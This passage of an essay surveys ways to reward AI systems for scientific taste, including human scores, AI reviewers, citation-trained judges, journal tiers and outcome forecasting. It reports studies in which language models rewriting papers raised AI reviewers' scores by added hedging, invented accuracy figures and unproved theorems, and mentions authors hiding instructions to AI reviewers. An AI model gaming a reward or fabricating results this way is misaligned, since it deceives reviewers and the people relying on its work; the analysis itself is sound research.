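Unreported attempts are even harder to catch, since checking the submitted code wouldn't reveal them. For the workshop, the AI Scientist-v2 generated about forty ideas. Yamada and colleagues chose three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. They disclosed this afterwards, but a reviewer could not have known from a paper how many others it was chosen from.

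The same kind of selection inside a study can produce a false result. Suppose the researcher in the restating study tries 20 wordings of the instruction, none of which has any effect. If each wording has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper that reports only that wording looks like a clean success, so training a model on reviewers' scores would tend to reward it for leaving out the others.

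### What averaging can and can't fix

One could reply to the NeurIPS experiments that a noisy reward can still be useful. Cortes and Lawrence treat each score as the sum of three parts: an assessment of the paper that all reviewers share, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared and personal parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27.

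Averaging shrinks the personal part of a score. If reviewers' opinions are independent, the variance of that part falls to 0.42 with three reviewers and 0.04 with thirty. Training on thousands of papers has a similar effect, because one reviewer's enthusiasm for a paper cancels out another's dislike of a similar one. Scores are therefore still usable when committees disagree, and the disagreement mostly means that training needs more scores.

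In practice, averaging scores within one committee seems to help less than this calculation suggests. With three independent reviewers per committee, the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but in 2014 it was 0.55. Discussion may be one reason. Huang points out that it brings a committee's scores closer together, which can look like agreement about quality even though a different committee might have settled on a different score.

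The larger problem is that the shared part of the score reflects whatever reviewers agree on, which need not be quality. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by number of references. Their decisions would match perfectly and still be wrong. Similarly, adding reviewers who don't open the code would do little to expose overlapping test data.

More data also makes a shared bias easier to learn. Suppose leaving out a control, such as the unrelated passage in the restating study, raises a paper's average score by 0.3 points. With ten papers that include the control and ten that omit it, random variation in the difference would be about 0.6 points, so the advantage would be hard to detect. With 5,000 of each, the random variation would fall to about 0.03 points and the advantage would be clear. A model trained on that many scores would learn to leave the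 control out.

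## Can a language model replace the human reviewer?

Old conference reviews don't provide scores for the new papers a model writes during training. If human reviewers took a week to review each batch of outputs in the modest training run described earlier, its 1,000 updates would take 19 years. At $50 each, the reviews would cost $25.6 million.

A language model that reads a paper and returns a review and a score could remove both obstacles. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence used one to review 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. At that pace and price, reviewing every output in the training run would take about three weeks and cost at most $512,000.

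### Three ways to build a reviewer

The simplest method is to prompt a general-purpose model. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) told their models to act as the best reviewer in the world, with extremely high standards. They listed criteria such as soundness, clarity and originality, then asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating from 1 to 10. This method needs no training data, so the model reviews with whatever preferences it had already learned.

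Another method is to fine-tune a model on human reviews, adjusting its weights to make the text and scores of real reviews more probable. Weng and colleagues built the judge for CycleResearcher this way.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning. The model writes several reviews of the same paper, each ending in a score, and each review gets a larger reward the closer its score is to the human average. If the human reviewers averaged 5.5, a review that gives the paper a 5 gets a larger reward than one that gives it an 8. Like fine-tuning, this method passes on any bias the human reviewers share.

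### AI reviewers agree mostly with each other

Baumann and colleagues randomly chose 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had two prompted models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review them. They compared the models' scores with those that human reviewers gave before any discussion with the authors.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 0.14 |
| A human and either model | 0.15 |
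| A human and GPT-5.1 | 0.26 |
| A human and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

The correlation between AI and human scores was low, at 0.15, but no lower than the correlation between two humans' scores. A model was therefore about as good a stand-in for a single human reviewer as another person. The models agreed with each other more than the humans did.

This matters when a trainer averages scores. If each human score mixes a shared view with a personal opinion, as Cortes and Lawrence assumed, a correlation of 0.14 between two humans' scores implies that each score correlates at 0.37 with the shared view. By the same reasoning, one AI score correlates at about 0.40 with it. Averaging more human scores would bring the correlation steadily closer to 1, but averaging scores from more AI reviewers like these two would never bring it above about 0.57, which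 the average of three human scores already reaches. These figures are rough because they rest on 60 papers, but they show how AI reviewers can agree closely on something that human reviewers don't share.

The models also scored papers higher than the human reviewers did, despite the instruction to keep high standards. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the humans. Raising every score by the same amount does no harm in GRPO, which only compares outputs within a group. A narrow range of scores is more of a problem. If eight papers all score between 6.9 and 7.1, GRPO's rescaling can make the differences between them affect the update as much as differences between 3 and 9 would.

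The AI reviewers' written reviews were also more alike than the human reviewers'. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how similar the lists were. For the sections on weaknesses and questions, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.84 for the AI reviewers and 0.66 for humans, where 1 is the maximum. Some of the similarity between AI reviews comes from stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of a large sample of reviews that people wrote or helped to write.

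Both models had the same prompt, which probably made their reviews more similar. The gap was much smaller among real conference reviews, where reviewers presumably used many different prompts and models.

### Do AI scores predict acceptance?

For this comparison, Baumann and colleagues used all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A text classifier labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The labels seem fairly reliable, since the classifier flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that authors publicly claimed were AI-written.

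The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well review scores predicted acceptance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, a paper's average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for its average AI score.

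Part of the gap may arise because papers usually had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to an AUC of 0.798 for human reviews against 0.751 for AI reviews. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. The area chairs who made the decisions could see the scores, so the lower AUC might mean only that they gave less weight to reviews that read like a language model's. People may also have chosen the scores in the "AI-generated" reviews, since the classifier examined only the text.

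### Higher scores without better science

The more serious problem for training is that a writer can easily raise an AI reviewer's score. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers with its AI review and asked for a version that would score higher. The model could change the text but couldn't run experiments. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

The experiment used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewer models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and all three reviewer models raised more scores than they lowered. The rewritten papers contained 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". The papers also became more similar to one another.

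The underlying science was unchanged, but some rewrites added unsupported results. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. Some scores may therefore have risen because of evidence that didn't exist.

Repeating the process appears to increase the gain. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues revised a paper's presentation over several rounds of AI feedback without changing its evidence. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points, and some criticisms of unchanged weaknesses softened or disappeared.

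*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that two recent models gave many papers higher scores when only the abstract's wording changed. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, a practice that several conferences treat as misconduct.

### Reviewers that flag a problem and accept anyway

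Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case in *BadScientist*. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments, using made-up data and various ways of making the results look convincing. Then o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reviewed the papers.

Jiang and colleagues first ran the same reviewers on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to decide which scores counted as acceptance. A threshold of 7 gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. They also used a lower threshold of 6.67, at which a real paper had an estimated chance of at least 50% that the conference had accepted it.

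The reviewers most often accepted fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier methods, 67% of them at the higher threshold and 82% at the lower one. Papers with cherry-picked comparisons did worst, but the reviewers still accepted 32% of them at the higher threshold, the same rate as for real submissions.

At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on how GPT-5 had made the results look better. Most of these concerns came from o3, which still gave acceptance-level scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. The other two models flagged far fewer papers, but they also often gave those papers acceptance-level scores. A trainer who used only the scores would have discarded the integrity concerns, which were the most useful part of these reviews.

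Asking the models to look for fabrication didn't solve the problem. Their accuracy on a mix of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model, o3, flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. When Jiang and colleagues added this check to the normal review, the share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the higher threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%.

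Jiang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, who might also struggle to recognise invented data from the text alone. But GPT-5 wrote these papers without feedback from the model reviewers, whereas a model in training would receive their scores at every update.

### Newer models criticise well but score less reliably

Models have improved since then. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did.

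An automated reviewer can write good criticism and still give a score that doesn't depend on the evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which Dycke and Gurevych edited 133 accepted papers. In 391 edited versions, they broke a link between a claim and its scientific support, and in another 540 they made changes that didn't affect soundness. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. Using such scores as a reward would do little to train a model to support its claims with evidence.

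Newer models vary in how generously they score papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. Most models gave higher scores than people, and the inflation was greatest for weak papers. This is a problem for training because Cortes and Lawrence found that human reviewers were best at identifying weak papers.

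### Where AI reviews have helped

AI reviewers have a much better record when used alongside people. For the AAAI pilot, Biswas and colleagues built a system that assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. To test it, they used a language model to insert errors into published papers. The system's final reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for reviews from a single prompt.

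Every paper that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. Authors and committee members could rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and they submitted 5,834 survey responses. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. They did worse on the other three because respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

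The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from AI, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Among the committee members who responded, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact, which a reward for scientific taste would most need to assess well.

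The AAAI reviews also contained no scores or recommendations. The pilot is good evidence that AI comments can help people, but it didn't test the scores that a trainer would use as a reward.

AI had an even smaller role at ICLR 2025, where Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised study in which a language model sent human reviewers optional suggestions for improving their reviews. The model didn't write the official reviews or change any scores. According to Wang and colleagues, 18,946 reviews received feedback, and reviewers revised 5,031 of them, or 27%. Judges found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, and the feedback led to more engagement when authors replied.

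### From assistant to reward

In both conference trials, people could ignore bad advice. ICLR reviewers left 73% of the reviews that received feedback unchanged, and only 14% of the AAAI committee members who responded reported that an AI review had changed their view of a paper. A mistaken comment mostly just wasted the reader's time. In training, however, the AI reviewer's score updates the model without a person checking it first.

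Suppose the researcher in the restating study leaves out the unrelated-passage condition, and an AI reviewer flags the lack of a comparison with other kinds of extra text. A researcher can read that comment and run the missing condition, but a model in training receives only a score and may find easier ways to raise it, such as arguing that the comparison is unnecessary or inventing the result. The rewriting models in Baumann and colleagues' experiment invented results without being trained to. If an invented comparison scores as well as a real one, the training update reinforces both equally.

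Human reviewers have weaknesses too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one person won't necessarily work on the next. An AI reviewer has the same weaknesses with every paper, so over a training run the model writing the papers could learn even the reviewer's slight preferences for certain phrasing.

Checking the results with a different AI reviewer would help less than it might seem, because the rewrites raised scores from models made by two different companies. It took human reviewers to show that CycleResearcher's best papers were worse than its own judge's scores suggested. Three human reviews for each of 100 papers would cost $15,000, so a trainer could afford to run the check ten times during training, for a total of $150,000. If the AI scores kept rising while the human scores levelled off, that would be a sign to stop training on the AI reviewer.

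## What does a model learn when it is trained on citations?

Human and AI reviewers score a paper before anyone has used it, whereas citations come later, from researchers who found the paper worth mentioning in their own work. Citations are also very easy to collect. Tong and colleagues used citations to train a judge and then an idea generator, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF).

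### From citation counts to a judge

Older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations, so raw counts make a poor label. Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, paired papers from the same subcategory with similar publication dates, and labelled the one with more citations as the better one. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify, because the difference is only 20% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

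The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. In testing, Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best judge started from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights.

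| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs with a wide citation gap | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 611 pairs of ICLR papers, labelled by review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs labelled by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without citation training. The trained judge's lead of 1.1 points is too small to mean much with 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers. Still, training brought a small open model up to the level of a leading commercial one. That matters for cost because even the modest training run described earlier would need about 1.8 million comparisons for a round robin within every group of eight.

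Some of the judge's accuracy could come from memory. When it correctly chose the paper on Open3D, a software library, its reasoning included the claim that the library had over 10,000 citations. Tong and colleagues tested it separately on papers published after the base model's release, which the model could not have read during its original training. Training on citations raised accuracy on those papers from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory explains little of the gain.

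The ICLR pairs were the easiest, although the result on them looks the most impressive. Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores, after dropping the papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. The two papers in a pair typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can rank papers this far apart may still be unable to choose between two good ones.

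### Four ideas in a tournament

The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, then writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Tong and colleagues sampled eight ideas for each prompt, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the judge prefers idea A to all the others, B to C and D, and C to D. The average win rate is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.373. GRPO rescales each win rate into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that idea.

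| Idea | Comparisons won | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

Any four ideas that the judge ranks consistently receive these same advantages, whether A is a breakthrough or just a slightly catchier version of B. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but still ranks D last, the first three ideas each get +0.58 and D gets −1.73. The update then discourages D and reinforces the other three equally.

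For the reward, Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge with 4 billion weights, which scored 77.3% on the main test. They asked it the same question about citations but told it to assume that both ideas came out at the same time.

### How much of the gain came from citations?

After training, the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its base model in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the seed papers came from after the training period. Its average win rate against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

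Tong and colleagues also trained a generator using a version of the 4-billion-weight judge that had not been trained on citation data. That generator beat the base model in 73.0% of comparisons, so 23 of the 31.5 points that the full method gained over an even split needed no citation training. Most of the improvement came from optimising for an ordinary language model's predictions of what researchers would cite.

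Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also decided the winners by voting on which idea in each pair would get more citations. On real papers, their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time. But the generator had trained against a judge that made the same prediction and probably had many of the same preferences, so accuracy on real papers doesn't establish accuracy on the generator's ideas. No human experts rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

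Their published examples give another reason for caution. Both the trained generator and its base model wrote abstracts that reported successful experiments nobody had run. The prompt encouraged this by asking for an abstract in the style of a typical academic paper. In one winning example, the generator proposed rewarding a language model for exploring answers it was unsure about, then claimed improvements in mathematics, programming and science. The evaluators gave some sensible reasons for preferring it, such as how easily other researchers could adopt it, but Gemini 3 Pro also called it "better-branded".

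There is good evidence that the judge learned to predict citations, but much weaker evidence that the generator acquired taste, even if taste means proposing ideas with long-term impact, as Tong and colleagues define it. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' excitement about a language model's ideas often faded once someone had carried them out, and no one has tested the RLCF generator's ideas this way.

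Fan and colleagues came closer to testing the judge against human taste in a study of seven quantum-algorithm researchers. They replaced their own shared preference model with the citation-trained judge, then adapted it to each researcher in the same way. The strict score was 0.644 with the citation judge, 0.693 with their own model, 0.667 with a judge that followed a written rubric, and 0.583 with a general-purpose judge. With only 70 test comparisons, the gap between 0.644 and 0.693 amounts to three or four choices. Training on citations may help predict what individual researchers prefer, but these results don't suggest that it works better than a rubric.

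### What citations reward besides quality

The judge's written reasoning offers some clues about what it learned, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In a pair from January 2025, one paper described Kimi k1.5, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and the other gave formally verified proofs for a method of learning trajectories. The judge called the proofs rigorous and valuable but chose the Kimi paper because its topic was popular, and that paper did receive more citations.

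A paper's citation count partly reflects the number of people working on its topic. A modest improvement to a method that 5,000 researchers use can collect more citations than a major advance in a field of 50. Matching papers by subcategory reduces this advantage, but a subcategory such as machine learning contains both very large and very small specialities.

Fame also helps a paper get chosen. The judge never saw authors' names, but it recognised a report on Gemini 2.5 as Google's and again chose correctly when it picked that report, giving "brand power" as a reason.

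Researchers cite the tools they use, so software and standard methods attract citations. In the Open3D pair, the library had more citations than a paper on a new method for processing 3D data. A good tool is a contribution, so the library's higher count isn't simply an error. But a reward that favours tools could teach a generator to propose another framework when a field needs tests of whether the existing ones work.

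Early luck also affects citation counts. Researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper with a few early citations tends to attract more. Two equally good papers might start with one citation each, with every new citation going to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the total so far. By the time they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. The gap would be wide enough for the RLCF training set 83% of the time, even though neither paper is better. If a coin toss decided each citation instead, the gap would be wide enough only about 9% of the time.

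Real citations are less arbitrary than those in this model, since a judge can predict them from an abstract with more than 80% accuracy. Luck also doesn't help one type of paper more than the other on average, so across 720,341 pairs it mostly adds noise. Fashion and fame are a bigger problem because they bias many labels in the same direction, and a judge can learn that bias.

The test on online attention suggests that it did. The labels in that test came from Altmetric, which counts mentions in news, social media, blogs and policy documents. Tong and colleagues note that the Altmetric score measures attention, not scientific quality. Their judge had never trained on these scores, yet it predicted them about as well as it predicted citations. They interpret this as evidence that its judgment transfers to other measures of what a community values, but it could equally mean that the judge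 learned, in large part, what gets noticed.

Citations can even favour findings that don't hold up. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined papers that other teams had tried to replicate, drawn from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded. The difference persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. They suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

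Those fields make up little of the RLCF training data, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be there. The restating study shows how it could arise. "Restating the question removes a fifth of errors" would probably attract more citations than "extra text helps, whatever it contains". Only the second, duller claim fits the data, but a judge that reads only titles and abstracts can't check that.

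### What the controls rule out

Tong and colleagues answer some of these objections with two stricter tests. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same quarter and subcategory. The second used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning. Training still raised the accuracy of both Qwen3 judges on these tests, by 8.3 to 11.8 points, though this was less than the gains of 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test.

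The judge must therefore have learned something besides which authors are famous or which broad topics are popular. But the controls don't rule out narrower influences, since a professor's two papers can have different co-authors, and only one of them may follow a trend. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias in citations and that their field categories are coarse.

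Matching also constrains the generator less than the judge. Each group of ideas starts from the same seed paper, but the prompt allows the generator to propose entirely new problems. If the judge is even slightly biased towards fashionable topics, training can shift the generator's ideas towards them. Tong and colleagues could have tested for this without experts or experiments by checking whether the generator's topics narrowed during training.

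### How long a label takes

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its entire future, but their labels are based only on the citations it has received so far. The 2025 test used citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 18 months old. In computer science and physics, that was enough time to find 300 pairs each with a gap of at least 32 citations. In mathematics, they lowered the minimum gap to 12 and still found only 104 pairs.

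Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, note that short-term citation counts predict long-term impact poorly. They forecast it better by fitting a curve to several years of each paper's citation history. Even this method fails for papers that researchers ignore for decades. For example, the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete received most of its citations after quantum information research grew in the 1990s. A model trained on one-year or even ten-year counts would learn to give such a paper a low score.

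The judge can predict in seconds how many citations an idea would attract, so training with it doesn't require waiting for real citations. But the judge learns from past papers, and the longer a trainer waits for reliable labels, the more outdated those papers become.

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly aimed at long-term impact, though it measured impact over two years. It first trained a model on human reviews, then used GRPO to bring the model's ratings closer to a target, which is the paper's citation count divided by five, capped at 10. The reward is 10 minus 1.8 times the distance from the target, so a rating of 6 for a paper with 20 citations earns 6.4. A rating of at least 7 for a paper with more than 150 citations earns 4 extra points.

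The test used the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers. The version trained only on human reviews reached 0.681, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the reviewers came before any training on citations.

Rasool and colleagues also report that their model gave a rating of 7 or more to 10.2% of high-impact rejected papers, while human reviewers did so for 1.8%. Part of that difference arises because the model rated the 1,000 papers almost a point higher on average. The human reviewers' correlation of 0.492 is also puzzling, because they gave the most-cited tenth of the papers an average of 5.32 and the least-cited tenth 5.06, a very small gap for a correlation that high. The result needs an independent check before anyone uses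 this model as a reward.

### Learning from journals instead

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) argues that a paper's citations accumulate slowly and depend on its journal's prestige and its authors' networks. It proposes training models on where a paper was published instead, which records a decision by editors and reviewers and is known as soon as the paper is accepted.

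Gong and colleagues sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", with help from experts. They reduced each paper to a short pitch containing its question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. This task is closer to judging an idea than RLCF's is, because the abstracts in RLCF usually include results. They fine-tuned models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field and tested them on new papers, where guessing among the four tiers would give 25% accuracy.

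The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while leading models without this training averaged around 32%. In management, the best fine-tuned model scored 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 36.2% individually and 41.6% by majority vote, not counting ties.

The gap between the model and the editors may have more to do with where one tier ends and the next begins than with taste. The editors agreed on exact tiers barely more often than chance, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better. When choosing the better of two pitches, which is also what a GRPO tournament requires, GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. This improvement is much smaller than the four-tier results suggest.

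A model could also predict tiers by learning what particular journals tend to publish. The management papers came from only 19 journals, so a few common topics or theories might identify a tier. Gong and colleagues argue that models don't rely on this kind of shortcut, because models without fine-tuning did little better than chance. But a model could learn the shortcut during fine-tuning. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on management papers scored 55.0% in management but averaged only 37.9% across the other seven fields, so much of what it learned was specific to management.

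Wording also mattered, at least for small models. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while that of the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Trainers usually prefer small reward models because they need less compute, but GPT-4.1-nano apparently depended on details that a generator could learn to imitate.

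Journal standards also change. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new papers, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The version trained on older papers labelled about 50% too many papers "exceptional". Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards, although the older training set was also somewhat smaller. Regular retraining would help, and this is easier with journal decisions than with citations because the new labels arrive sooner.

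How to train on these decisions is less clear. Gong and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning, similar to how Tong and colleagues trained their judge, but the model reached only 40.3% in management. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is hard to put into words. Tong and colleagues' judge did improve with written reasoning, so the difference between the two results could also come from the task or this particular training set-up.

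The fine-tuned models' confidence was at least a good guide to their accuracy. The most confident tenth of predictions averaged 94.6% accuracy across the eight fields. A trainer could use only those predictions and send the rest to human experts. But the models predict where journals would publish a paper, and Gong and colleagues warn that the models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant theories. An original idea of a kind that editors have historically rejected could therefore get a confident low score and never reach an expert.

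## Can a model be trained to predict results before they are known?

A model's prediction can be scored against the result of an experiment, so the label doesn't depend on people's opinions of the research the way ratings, reviews and citations do. For example, if a model predicts that restating the question will cut errors on word problems by at least 10%, a researcher can run the study and check.

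A trainer could reward a model for accurate predictions, in the hope that it learns how experiments tend to turn out. A trainer could also build an accurate forecaster first and use its predictions to reward a model that proposes ideas. This could save a lot of the money needed to run experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that testing 25,600 proposals for training a small language model would take about 1.15 million processor-hours and cost over $16 million.

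### Rewarding honest probabilities

A reward that only counts right and wrong answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded prediction. Asking for probabilities solves this if the reward doesn't encourage the model to misstate them. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

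The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose the event has an 80% chance. A forecast of 0.8 then has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. In general, if the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 0.8 would average 0.32 and a forecast of 1 only 0.20, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

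### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and asked which method did better on most of the benchmarks reported in the paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool to search for related papers. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

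The fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues describe untuned models, including o3, as no better than random guessing. But like Tong and colleagues, they counted an answer as correct only if it was right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The untuned models may therefore have had some skill. GPT-4.1 scored only 48% when fine-tuned to write out its reasoning first. Gong and colleagues had similar trouble with journal tiers.

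Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs in their own areas, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, which could be luck. The most accurate researchers from each area, picked after the fact, were together right on 60%.

The test most relevant to a reward used 35 unpublished ideas from the project in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from humans and AI. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped ties, which left 33 pairs. The system predicted 21 correctly, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%. This is encouraging, but the interval includes 50%, so the system may have been guessing. Always picking the baseline would also be a fairer comparison than a coin toss, since it would do well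 if most new ideas failed.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that much smaller models, with 8 billion weights, can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in natural language processing and used 10,619 for training. For each pair, the model had to predict which idea scored higher on a particular benchmark. They also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

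| Model | Language-processing pairs | Pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |

Guessing would again score 25%. The small model beat GPT-5 only on the kind of pair it had trained on, so much of what it learned was probably specific to language processing. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without training on them, which is better evidence that some of the skill carries over.

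### Predicting the size of an effect

Knowing which of two ideas will do better doesn't tell a researcher whether either is worth running. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to predict the new score after a change to a working solution. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented 288 changes on eight small machine-learning tasks, and 269 of the changes gave usable results. For half of the changes, these three models were told to propose a plausible idea that would make the score worse. The five forecasting models saw the task, the current code and score, the idea and the code that implemented it.

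Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, meaning the actual results accounted for 49% of the variation in its predictions. Fable 5.1 reached 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, GLM-5.3 0.18 and Kimi K3 0.13. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and Kimi K3 69%. Performance depended heavily on the task, with Opus 5.5 ranging from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments.

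An R² of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.7, which would make the forecaster a strong proxy for the change in score. Ideas from real idea generators would probably be harder to judge, because asking for bad ideas as well as good ones widened the range of results. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so random variation between runs lowers the score even a perfect forecaster could reach.

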